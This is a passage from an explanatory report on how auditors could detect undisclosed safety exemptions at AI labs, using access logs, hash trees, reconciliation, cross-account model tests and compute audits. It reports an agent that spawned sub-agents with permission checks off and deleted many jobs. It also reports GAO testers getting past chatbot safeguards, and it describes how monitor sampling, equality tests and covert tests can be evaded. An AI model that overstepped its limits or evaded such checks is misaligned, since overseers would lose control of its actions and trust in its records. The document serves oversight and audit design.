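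Separately from redaction, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. Outsiders know least about these models, so they would be a natural place to hide an exemption. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. That would help if executives had hidden something from the board, but it wouldn't help the public if the committee knew about an exemption and stayed quiet.

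### The dispute over Apollo's access

The right to speak about limits had its first real test within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to study training, evaluations and internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said the terms didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

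OpenAI disputes this. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" before the two sides had finished talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo. It wrote that the access "is less than what OpenAI promised in their announcement", and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's pledge. It judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

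Meinke and Chen could both be partly right. Meinke was describing the full scope as he understood OpenAI's position, while Chen was describing the initial access, so OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. But this doesn't fit the announcement very well, because OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage of Apollo's work, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviours. "Selected" lets OpenAI choose which ones to share, but "models" implies more than one. It isn't clear from Chen's quoted remarks what Apollo will get.

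The talks were continuing as of December 5. The dispute shows that an evaluator can announce a pilot before it knows what it will be allowed to see. It is not evidence that OpenAI is hiding an exemption, because a company can restrict access for many ordinary reasons.

### Would they have found an exempted account or project?

None of these arrangements would likely have found the exemption described in the previous section, where an engineer switched off the classifiers for a biotechnology company at the chief executive's request. The evidence would be in the account settings, the billing records and the company's list of shareholders, which are outside every evaluator's scope. Even if Apollo spent four months testing every OpenAI model, it might never learn which customers use them without classifiers.

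An internal project that a lab has secretly excused from monitoring would be easier to find. METR's visit to Anthropic in March came closest to the right kind of search, because its evaluator looked for ways to keep agents from being monitored. But METR examined only part of the system, so an exempted project could have been in the rest. A similar evaluator with access to all of the monitoring could compare the agents that ran with those the monitors covered.

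METR's longer stay gave it data on training compute and staffing. A project that used a lot of chips but appeared nowhere else might have stood out, although METR was looking for overall trends and had no particular reason to check each project. A small team using an existing model would hardly have affected the figures.

Apollo's original plan also had a fair chance of detecting an undisclosed exemption. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research wants developers to support the claim, among others, that no model ever attempted to subvert its developers during internal deployment. Confirming this requires establishing where the models ran and whether anyone was watching, so missing records would be a problem for Apollo even though it wasn't looking for favouritism. If OpenAI really does confine Apollo to one part of one model's training, that chance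 almost disappears.

At OpenAI, METR could notice missing monitoring records in the run it is studying, but not in another run. Its proposed assessment of OpenAI's monitors would be more useful if it covered what activity they don't monitor as well as how well they work. Transluce might find an odd transcript. Goodfire could learn a lot about a model without learning who is allowed to use it.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a minimum that would be much better for internal projects. They want evaluators to check whether monitors adequately cover consequential agent activity, what restrictions apply to agents, and whether agents can get around those restrictions. They also recommend continuous assessment, which would make it harder for a lab to switch a safeguard back on just before a visit. Their paper focuses on a lab's own use of AI, so an exemption for a favoured customer could still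 go unnoticed.

An evaluator would need to be assigned as an auditor to find a customer with an undisclosed exemption, and would have to compare every account's settings in the live systems with the published rule. European Central Bank inspectors already get read-only access to the relevant systems of the banks they visit. A lab could replace customers' names with codes at first and identify only the accounts that needed an explanation.

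This work may fit better in compliance audits than in assessments of model behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Such an auditor would at least check whether the lab had followed its rules, but would still need access to the systems where an exemption might be.

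## Access logs and the search for missing entries

An auditor with access to a lab's live systems sees only the current settings. To find out which safeguards were on at an earlier date, the auditor needs an access log, which records who used which model version or system, when, and with which safeguards on. A log may be the only evidence left of an exemption that somebody has since switched off. Cryptography can very reliably reveal that someone has altered an entry, but it is much harder to detect that an entry was never recorded.

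### What an entry should record

Take the chief executive from the earlier example, who has an engineer switch off the classifiers for a biotechnology company that the lab never vetted. A useful entry for one of that company's sessions would contain:

- the user, meaning the account and the particular login or key behind the request
- the model version that answered
- the time, from a clock that the user can't change
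- the safeguards active on that request, including which classifiers ran and what they found
- the authority for any exception, meaning who approved it, when, and under which rule

An auditor could search the log for entries that show no classifier ran and list no approval. The biotechnology company's entry would match, but a vetted partner's would not, because it would list an approval.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises similar lists from compliance guidance, which include the human who authorised an action and the result of any policy check. The guidance also recommends writing the record when the event happens rather than reconstructing it afterwards.

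A product name isn't enough to identify the model version in a log, because a lab can run several copies under one name. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a cryptographic check that the version a lab tested is the version it deployed. A log could support this check by recording a code computed from the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues point out that a lab can change its settings for some users or at certain times of day, so the log also needs to record the safeguards applied to each request.

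AI agents make it harder to record who the user is, because one request can set off a chain in which agents start other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping the agents' records coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates them. Each agent's entries should name the person who started the chain.

### Eleven months without classifier records

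In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its records that had lasted eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's disclosures, the gap affected about 50,000 people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on models. Only the vendors had vetted them. The flag that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

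*AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) adds that the switch was originally meant for internal testing. If so, it resembles FTX's "allow negative" setting, which also began with an innocent purpose. But nobody has suggested that Anthropic meant to favour the contractors, and the company reported the gap itself, so this was probably a mistake rather than a hidden exemption.

A log that contains only alarms looks the same whether a classifier found nothing or never ran. The log should therefore record every classifier run, including those that find nothing. With such entries, anyone who compared the daily totals of contractor exchanges and classifier runs would have seen an average of roughly 400,000 exchanges and no runs.

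Anthropic had at least kept transcripts, which it later searched with another model, Claude Sonnet 5. The model flagged 62 transcripts that did not come from deliberate safety testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

### Sampling sessions or checking every account

Suppose the lab's model handles 10 million sessions in a month, and 200 of them belong to the biotechnology company. An auditor picks 1,000 sessions at random and reads them. Each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being exempt, so the chance that the auditor sees at least one exempt session is 1 − (49,999/50,000)^1,000, or about 2%.

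To have a 95% chance of finding at least one exempt session, a reviewer must sample about 150,000 sessions. This number is approximately 3 divided by the exempt share, here 0.00002. At one session a minute, a person would need 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

If the log correctly records which safeguards were on, a computer can search all 10 million entries for sessions that ran without a classifier, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. Sampling matters when that record is missing or unreliable and someone has to read the sessions.

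Anthropic uses AI to read samples of its internal traffic, at rates that vary widely. The rates in the table come from ai.rud.is. An added column shows the chance that the monitor would read at least one of 200 exempt sessions, assuming it picks whole sessions at random.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitor reads | Chance of reading at least one of 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All | Certain |
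| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | Almost certain |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 33% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 4% |

These monitors look for misbehaving AI, so they might read an exempt session and not flag it. About 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. Still, the last two rows suggest that a small exemption outside the usual agent software could easily escape this kind of monitoring.

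Checking accounts is far more effective. If the lab has 50,000 accounts, a database query can list the safeguard settings of all of them, so the auditor is certain to find the biotechnology company even if it has never used its exemption.

That certainty depends on a complete list of accounts, which Barings' London office lacked when Nick Leeson hid account 88888. An auditor can partly compensate by checking that every account number in the access log, the invoices and the login system is also in the settings database. The auditor would also have to read the code, in case someone wrote an exemption there.

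### How an outsider can detect a changed entry

A computer can turn any text into a short code called a hash, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a fingerprint.

A hash tree combines the fingerprints of many log entries into one. With four entries, it works like this:

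1. The lab computes a fingerprint for each entry: F1, F2, F3 and F4.
2. It joins F1 to F2 and computes the fingerprint of the pair, F12. It does the same with F3 and F4 to get F34.
3. It joins F12 to F34 and computes the top fingerprint, T.
4. It sends T to an outside auditor, who keeps it.

Suppose entry 3 records that the biotechnology company's classifiers were off, and a week later someone changes "off" to "on". This changes F3, which changes F34, which changes the top. When the auditor recomputes the tree from the log, the result no longer matches T. Deleting entry 3 would also change the top.

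A lab can prove what it recorded about one customer without revealing the other entries. To prove entry 3, the lab supplies that entry along with F4 and F12. The auditor computes F3, joins it to F4 to get F34, joins F12 to F34, and compares the result with T. The lab has to supply two fingerprints for a log of four entries and only 24 for a log of 10 million, because each level of the tree has half as many fingerprints as the one below.

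If the lab adds four more entries to the tree, it combines them into F5678 and then joins T to F5678 to make a new top. An auditor who kept T can repeat this last step and confirm that the original four entries are still there, unchanged.

None of this is new, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) acknowledges. The paper describes a system that produces lasting receipts for an AI system's policy decisions but has no outside witness. A witness is essential for catching a dishonest lab, because if nobody outside the lab holds T, the lab can edit entry 3, rebuild the tree and present a log that looks perfect. A lab could also send different fingerprints to different auditors, so auditors should compare what they receive.

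### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses hash trees to check on companies that people have to trust. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser looks for a certificate from a recognised company confirming that the site belongs to that bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran.

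Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as hash trees. A company that issues a certificate submits it to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to adding the certificate within a set time, typically a day. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack receipts. Independent monitors keep the logs' root hashes and check that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

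In September 2015 Google found an unrequested certificate for google.com in the public certificate logs. The issuer, Symantec, searched its own records and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found more in a few minutes using only the logs, and Symantec's count eventually passed 2,600. Symantec's first search was badly incomplete, though not necessarily dishonest. An outsider could show the gaps because Symantec did not control the logs.

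Certificate Transparency also discourages missing entries, since an unlogged certificate is almost useless if the main browsers reject it. A lab could adopt a similar rule by programming its servers to answer a request only after the log has issued a receipt. An engineer would then have to change the server software to exempt an account from logging, and a code reviewer might notice. But a lab would run both the log and the servers, whereas Google and Apple could enforce the rule on Symantec because they made the browsers. Outsiders also couldn't read a lab's log freely, because it would contain customers' private business.

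### Comparing the log with other records

A hash tree can show that nobody has changed the entries in a log, but not that the log contains every event. If the lab's software never sends the biotechnology company's sessions to the log, every hash will still match. Numbering the entries exposes deletions, because they leave gaps in the sequence, but it doesn't expose events that never received a number.

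Auditors can look for missing entries by comparing the access log with records that other systems made for their own purposes, a method called reconciliation. For example, an auditor might compare one day's requests from four accounts as recorded in the access log, the billing system and the network gateway (the machine through which customers' requests enter the lab).

| Account | Access log | Billing | Network gateway |
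|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,400 | 12,400 | 12,400 |
| B | 3,100 | 3,100 | 3,112 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 860 |
| D | 5,000 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| Total | 20,500 | 19,700 | 21,372 |

Account A's request counts match across all the records. Account B's 12 extra requests may have failed before they reached the model. If so, the gateway's error records should show the failures. Account D made 800 requests without paying for them, perhaps by using promotional credit, but all of them appear in the access log.

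Account C is the worrying one because it sent 860 requests that appear in neither the access log nor the bills. The auditor would look it up in the identity system, which records who created each account and who can log in to it. If the account belonged to the biotechnology company, the auditor would want to know who had arranged for its requests to go unlogged and unbilled.

Research inside the lab may not pass through the gateway or produce a bill. There the auditor could use the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. If the scheduler shows that a job loaded a frontier model and ran for nine hours, the access log should show who used it. (A later section covers accounting for the chips themselves.)

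This comparison might have helped Anthropic in one incident. ai.rud.is reports that an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents because of this damage. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic deliberately exempted this employee from logging, but a deliberate exemption would have left the same gap in the records.

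Reconciliation could also help Anthropic answer questions from Congress. After the company found three real-world break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the Office of Rep. Casar asked which period, models and kinds of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents. The office later complained that the company had not fully answered. Anthropic could answer much more convincingly if it matched the runs it reviewed against a list of every evaluation job its scheduler had started, and asked outside partners for their own lists.

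Large sets of records never match perfectly. Clocks disagree, software sends some requests twice, and a busy log can lose entries, which is why *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* examines whether a log stays complete under real load. If just 0.1% of 10 million sessions fail to match for innocent reasons, the auditor has 10,000 discrepancies to explain, and the biotechnology company's 200 would be hard to find among them. Sorting the discrepancies by account makes the company's much easier to see, because innocent errors usually affect a small share of many accounts' sessions, while none of an unlogged account's sessions match.

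The lab also owns the billing system, the gateway and the scheduler, so their records are less independent than the Singapore exchange's margin figures were in the Barings case. But different teams usually run these systems for different purposes. To keep the biotechnology company out of all three sets of records, the chief executive would need help from more people, any of whom might refuse or talk.

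### People who can change both the settings and the log

Leeson ran both the trading at Barings' Singapore office and the department that processed the trades, so he controlled the records of his own losing trades. The standard protection against this is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no single person can carry it out and conceal it. The US standards agency NIST lists separation of duties in its main catalogue of security controls, along with protecting logs from unauthorised changes and deletion.

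No one at a lab who can switch off or change a classifier should be able to edit the log. Someone outside the requester's chain of command should approve each exception. Anthropic already lists approval by two people among its controls on access to model weights, according to ai.rud.is. Applying the same rule to classifier settings would prevent an engineer from exempting an account alone.

Engineers sometimes need to change a setting quickly, for example when a faulty classifier blocks every customer. A lab can let one person act in an emergency if the log records the change immediately and somebody else reviews it the next day.

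Separation of duties works much better against a rogue administrator than against a chief executive, because both teams ultimately report to the chief executive. This is the strongest reason to send the log's top fingerprint outside the company automatically, perhaps every hour. An outsider could then tell if the chief executive had someone rewrite old entries. The lab should also record whenever someone switches off logging, and alert a board committee or outside auditor each time.

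### Staff privacy and how long to keep records

A complete log of internal use would reveal a lot about employees, because people ask AI models about their health, marriages and disputes with managers. An employee might ask a lab's own model how to report the lab to a regulator, and the people the report concerns could then read this in the log. Employees who fear this may use other tools, which would leave the lab with a worse record of how they use AI.

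An auditor can look for exemptions without reading anyone's conversations. The log can store the user, model version, time, safeguards and approval separately from the conversation text, and replace each employee's name with a code. The auditor would ask for a name only when an entry had no valid approval. The lab should also record who reads the log, so that managers can't browse it unnoticed.

Separating the text also makes it easier to keep records for long enough. Anthropic has offered many customers "zero data retention", although its *Previous goals* acknowledges that doing this for everyone would make misuse much harder to detect. ai.rud.is reports that the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests.

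A 30-day retention period may be long enough to catch an attacker, but it is far too short to find an old exemption. Alameda was exempt from liquidation for about two and a half years and could carry a negative balance for even longer, and the gap in Anthropic's classifiers lasted eleven months. A lab could delete conversations after 30 days and still keep the entries about safeguards and approvals for several years. If the hash tree contains a fingerprint of each conversation, the lab can delete the text and keep the fingerprint without breaking the tree. It should add a random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint.

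The EU's code of practice asks signatories to keep documentation of their safety measures and key risk decisions for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). An approved exception might well count as a key risk decision, though an ordinary log entry probably would not.

### What labs disclose about their own logs

A former OpenAI researcher argues in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that labs should at least log all internal use of their frontier models and analyse the logs afterwards. Few labs have publicly said that they do.

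In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), companies could tick a box saying they log all inputs and outputs from broad internal use and keep them for at least 30 days. Only one company seems to have ticked it. OpenAI instead pointed to its policy on models with Critical capabilities, and Anthropic described a "nuanced" approach that depends on the product, the classifier and the use. In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai ticked the box. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan for monitoring internal use at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

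OpenAI has disclosed more elsewhere. It monitors "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and can see each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and tool use. Outsiders don't know which deployments count as non-standard, and an exempted project could be one of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also mentions recording every agent action in an "uneditable database", but only as an example of a possible safeguard.

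Anthropic has been unusually open about the gaps in its monitoring. It admits that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it, which it describes only in the unredacted Risk Report. This redaction is sensible, since the details would help anyone trying to avoid the monitors. After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of frontier agents.

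Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it has also begun signing all the text its models produce internally, and has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. The signing has already caught one rare and harmless error. These signatures make it harder to tamper with a model's output or swap the model unnoticed, but they don't show whether a classifier was on or who allowed it to be off.

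Anthropic's most relevant goal is to have central logs of its critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027, a state it calls "eyes on everything". If completed, the logs could make it much harder for an Anthropic executive to hide an exempted project. However, the goal covers only "critical" activities, and Anthropic decides which ones qualify, so the logs might leave out a favoured customer's account.

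## Testing whether every user gets the same model and safeguards

An outsider who can't see a lab's logs can open several accounts, send the same requests through each one and compare the answers, without the lab's cooperation or knowledge. This can reveal that one class of customer gets a different model or looser safeguards, but the method is limited because the outsider can't open the favoured customer's account.

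### Comparing two accounts

A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, because it chooses each word partly at random. A difference between the answers two accounts receive is evidence of unequal treatment only if it is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose a tester sends a borderline request ten times from each of two accounts. The lab blocks it eight times on account A and five times on account B. To see whether this could be luck, the tester writes the 20 results on cards, then repeatedly shuffles them and deals two piles of ten. About 35% of the deals produce a gap of at least three, so the result is very weak evidence that the lab treats the accounts differently. With 100 requests per account, 80 blocks against 50 would be strong evidence, because fewer than one deal in 10,000 would produce a gap that large.

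A tester who compares many accounts needs stronger evidence from each comparison. With 100 comparisons and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the tester should expect about five false alarms even if the lab treats everyone alike. Lowering the risk in each comparison to 0.05% (5% divided by 100) keeps the risk of any false alarm across all 100 to 5% or less.

Accounts can also differ for innocent reasons. A lab may try a new version on some users first, or apply stricter safeguards to an account it suspects of misuse. A careful tester would therefore:

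- open at least two accounts of each type, to see how much supposedly identical accounts differ
- use the same settings and country, and turn off any memory of earlier conversations
- alternate requests between the accounts, so that an update during the test affects both
- repeat the test on another day before treating a difference as real.

The choice of requests matters at least as much, because switching off the classifiers for one account won't change that account's answers to history questions.

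| What differs between the accounts | Everyday requests | Requests near a safeguard's limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Usually detectable | Usually detectable |
| A classifier that blocks answers | Not detectable | Detectable, unless the model itself refuses |
| Monitoring that only alerts the lab's staff | Not detectable | Not detectable |

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

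Counting blocked requests says little about which model is answering. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test that compares the text itself. It takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It averages this similarity over pairs from the first service, pairs from the second, and mixed pairs with one answer from each:

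distance = average within the first + average within the second − 2 × average of the mixed pairs

If both services run the same model, mixed pairs are about as similar as pairs from the same service, and the distance is close to zero. In a simple example based on the blocked requests above, the whole text of each result is either "blocked" or "answered". Two random results from account A match 68% of the time, two from account B match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − (2 × 0.50) = 0.18. The tester can then shuffle the results, as before, to see how often chance alone gives a distance that large.

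Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had the models continue 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, about ten times each. Some of the altered models were quantised, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. Others carried a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it detected the mildest quantisation much less often.

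It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after one short round of training. This worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. So if a lab gave a favoured customer a version retrained to refuse less, harmless prompts might be enough to tell it apart from the ordinary one. But the fine-tuning result comes from a single small model, and a tester would still need answers from the customer's account.

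The researchers then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the genuine models for comparison. The answers from 11 of the 31 services didn't match. Perplexity failed every test, and some services were as far from the genuine model as a completely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

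A failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because quantisation or a software bug can also make a test fail. No one suggested that these companies were favouring particular customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret, so outsiders can't run a genuine copy for comparison. But they can compare two accounts, using one as the reference for the other. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) took a similar approach to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It compared three resellers' answers with those from the official services. One reseller's "GPT-5" differed measurably from the real GPT-5 on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the answers sampled.

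### Providers that try to evade the test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined what happens when a provider tries to cheat. They found that the distance test did no better than chance when a quantised copy answered only 20% of requests. On smaller models, the test rarely detected quantisation even when the copy answered every request. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

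The same weaknesses would help a lab hide an exemption. If the lab relaxed safeguards for a customer on only one subject, a tester with access to that customer's account could send hundreds of requests about other subjects and see nothing unusual.

Honest providers can also fail these tests. Cai and colleagues note that differences in hardware and software can make two services running the same model give noticeably different answers. When they turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to various commercial services and to their own copies of two models, the outputs never matched exactly.

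Log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each token, give a much stronger signal, but the provider decides whether to supply them. As of March 2025, OpenAI supplied them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic didn't supply them at all. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users could reliably catch a determined provider, and considered hardware proof of which model ran more promising.

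*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that cheat on only some requests. The auditor runs each returned text through the genuine model and calculates how likely that model was to produce each token. This is close to checking individual answers, but the verdict applies to the service as a whole. The method must keep false alarms at or below 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation, which addresses the hardware and software differences that caused problems for earlier tests.

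*API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. Inside a closed lab, an auditor could check a customer's stored answers in the same way for signs that a less guarded version had written them. Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an output might serve the same purpose, but neither method would reveal a missing classifier.

A single test also can't detect an exemption granted later. Regular testing would help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) mentions a project that tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, though a regulator could presumably afford more.

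Regular testing also produces more false alarms. If a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 79%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead adds up evidence over time, using a statistic designed for testers who check results continuously and stop whenever they like. It also describes a method that uses prompts with two or more almost equally likely next tokens, so that even a slight change in the model can alter the answer.

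Methods this sensitive may produce alarms that nobody can interpret. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) says that change detection should respond to any change, "however small", which would include routine updates unrelated to safeguards. By contrast, tests designed to tell one model from another typically miss changes in how a provider runs a model under the same name, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). A lab could therefore truthfully tell two customers that they use the same model while running it differently for each.

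### The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta didn't release

A lab can also give testers a different model from the one it releases. LMArena ranks chatbots by showing people answers from two unnamed models and asking which they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417. The score came from an experimental version, which was different from the one people could download. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, it put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

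In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which this version consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

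Meta had disclosed part of this in its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces in *llama 4*. The announcement credited the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena thought Meta had misinterpreted LMArena's policy, and changed the policy to prevent further confusion. The case involved a popularity ranking, not an exemption from a safety rule, but a lab could do the same thing with a safety test by giving evaluators a version with strong safeguards and selling one with weaker safeguards.

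People could resolve the Maverick dispute because they had answers from both versions. Evaluators of a closed model could prepare for a similar dispute by saving the answers they get before release. They could later send the same prompts from an ordinary account and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. If the answers didn't match, the lab would have to explain what had changed. It might have a good explanation, since labs often keep improving a model until release.

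### The GAO's covert tests

LMArena depended on the version that Meta chose to submit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, avoided this problem by not telling the companies about its tests. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and released the results on November 18.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that GAO assigned the chatbots to these scenarios at random. All four resisted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO got around the safeguards with common techniques and obtained a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. It used its own research,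 surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were feasible.

Because the companies didn't know about the tests, they couldn't give GAO a specially prepared model or account. This is the best reason for other agencies to copy the method. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. That was sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the tests.

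GAO tested whether someone could defeat the chatbots' safeguards, not whether every user had the same ones. It ran only one test on each chatbot, so the results can't show differences between accounts. They are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, and Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). An agency could check for equal treatment by sending the same requests from new, old, personal and business accounts and comparing how often each type of account triggered a safeguard.

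The agency would have to compare rates across accounts, because GAO obtained dangerous answers even with safeguards on. One dangerous answer from a favoured customer's account would therefore not prove that the lab had switched anything off. FedScoop reports that one company discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with GAO. The company said that its model had refused about a third of them, given benign answers to another third, and steered others towards something less harmful. If the model refused hardly any of the same prompts from a second account, that would be much better evidence of an exemption than one dangerous answer.

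Covert tests could also help an auditor check a lab's access log. The agency has a record of what it sent and when, which the lab can't edit. If some of the agency's requests are missing from the log, or appear without a classifier result, the log is incomplete. This check would be more independent than comparing the log with the lab's bills, but it would only reveal gaps that affect ordinary accounts.

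### The account a tester can't use

An agency could open 1,000 accounts and still miss the exemption given to the biotechnology company in the earlier example. An employee of that company could help by sending an agreed set of requests, which an investigator would also send from an ordinary account. A large difference between the responses would be evidence that the company was treated differently. An investigator with legal powers might be able to make the company cooperate. In either case, the investigator would still have to rule out that the company was a properly vetted partner.

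If a favoured customer offers a public product built on the lab's model, outsiders may also be able to send requests through that product and compare the answers with those from an ordinary account. The customer's own instructions and filters would also affect the answers, so only a large difference would suggest an exemption.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests, and keeping the test secret from the company doesn't prevent this. If an artificially worded request looks like a test, the model might refuse something it would otherwise have answered. Two accounts could then seem identical even if one had no classifiers, because the model would refuse the request on both.

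More natural requests would make the test harder to recognize, but the statistical analysis requires repeated prompts. Gao and colleagues sent each of 25 prompts ten times, which looks very much like an audit. A tester could spread the requests over several days and vary the wording, but would then need more answers to reach the same confidence.

Comparing accounts also can't detect favouritism that a lab has trained into the model everyone uses. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits limited to a model's answers can miss a narrow secret loyalty, which is a trained disposition to covertly serve one party's interests. They also found that inspecting the training data can reveal it.

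## Verifying how compute is used

Labs also make promises about how they use their chips when no customer is involved, and comparing accounts reveals nothing about that use. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

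OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its chips from OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, an April 2026 *New Yorker* article put the share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

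If these accounts are right, OpenAI fell far short of what most readers would have thought it promised. But the wording left it several possible defences. The announcement said that "many teams" would contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might count. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The four years end in July 2027, so if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could still claim that the promise isn't due yet.

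It is also unclear whether this was a hidden exemption. Executives refused the team's requests, but Kahn doesn't report that they excused a particular project from the pledge. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people talked about it.

### What it takes to check a promised share

To check a promise like this, an auditor first needs an agreed total. Compute that a lab has "secured" might mean only the chips it is running, or it might include chips it has ordered. The auditor also needs to know whether the share is measured in chips or in computing power. Suppose a lab has 10,000 old chips and 10,000 new ones that are three times as fast. If it gives its safety team 4,000 old chips, the team has 20% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power.

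The auditor also needs a definition of which work counts toward the lab's target. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but also makes it easier to sell. A lab short of its target could relabel such projects as safety research. The lab and the auditor should agree on the categories in advance, and the auditor should check what a sample of the jobs did.

Finally, the auditor needs a record of every job, including its owner, purpose, chips and running time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that frontier labs probably already track compute meticulously to control costs and plan infrastructure, and describes categorising the uses as the main difficulty. Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the private information that auditors should receive. With those records, an auditor could have reported compliance with the Superalignment pledge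 as a single percentage, without revealing anything about the research.

### Compute accounting

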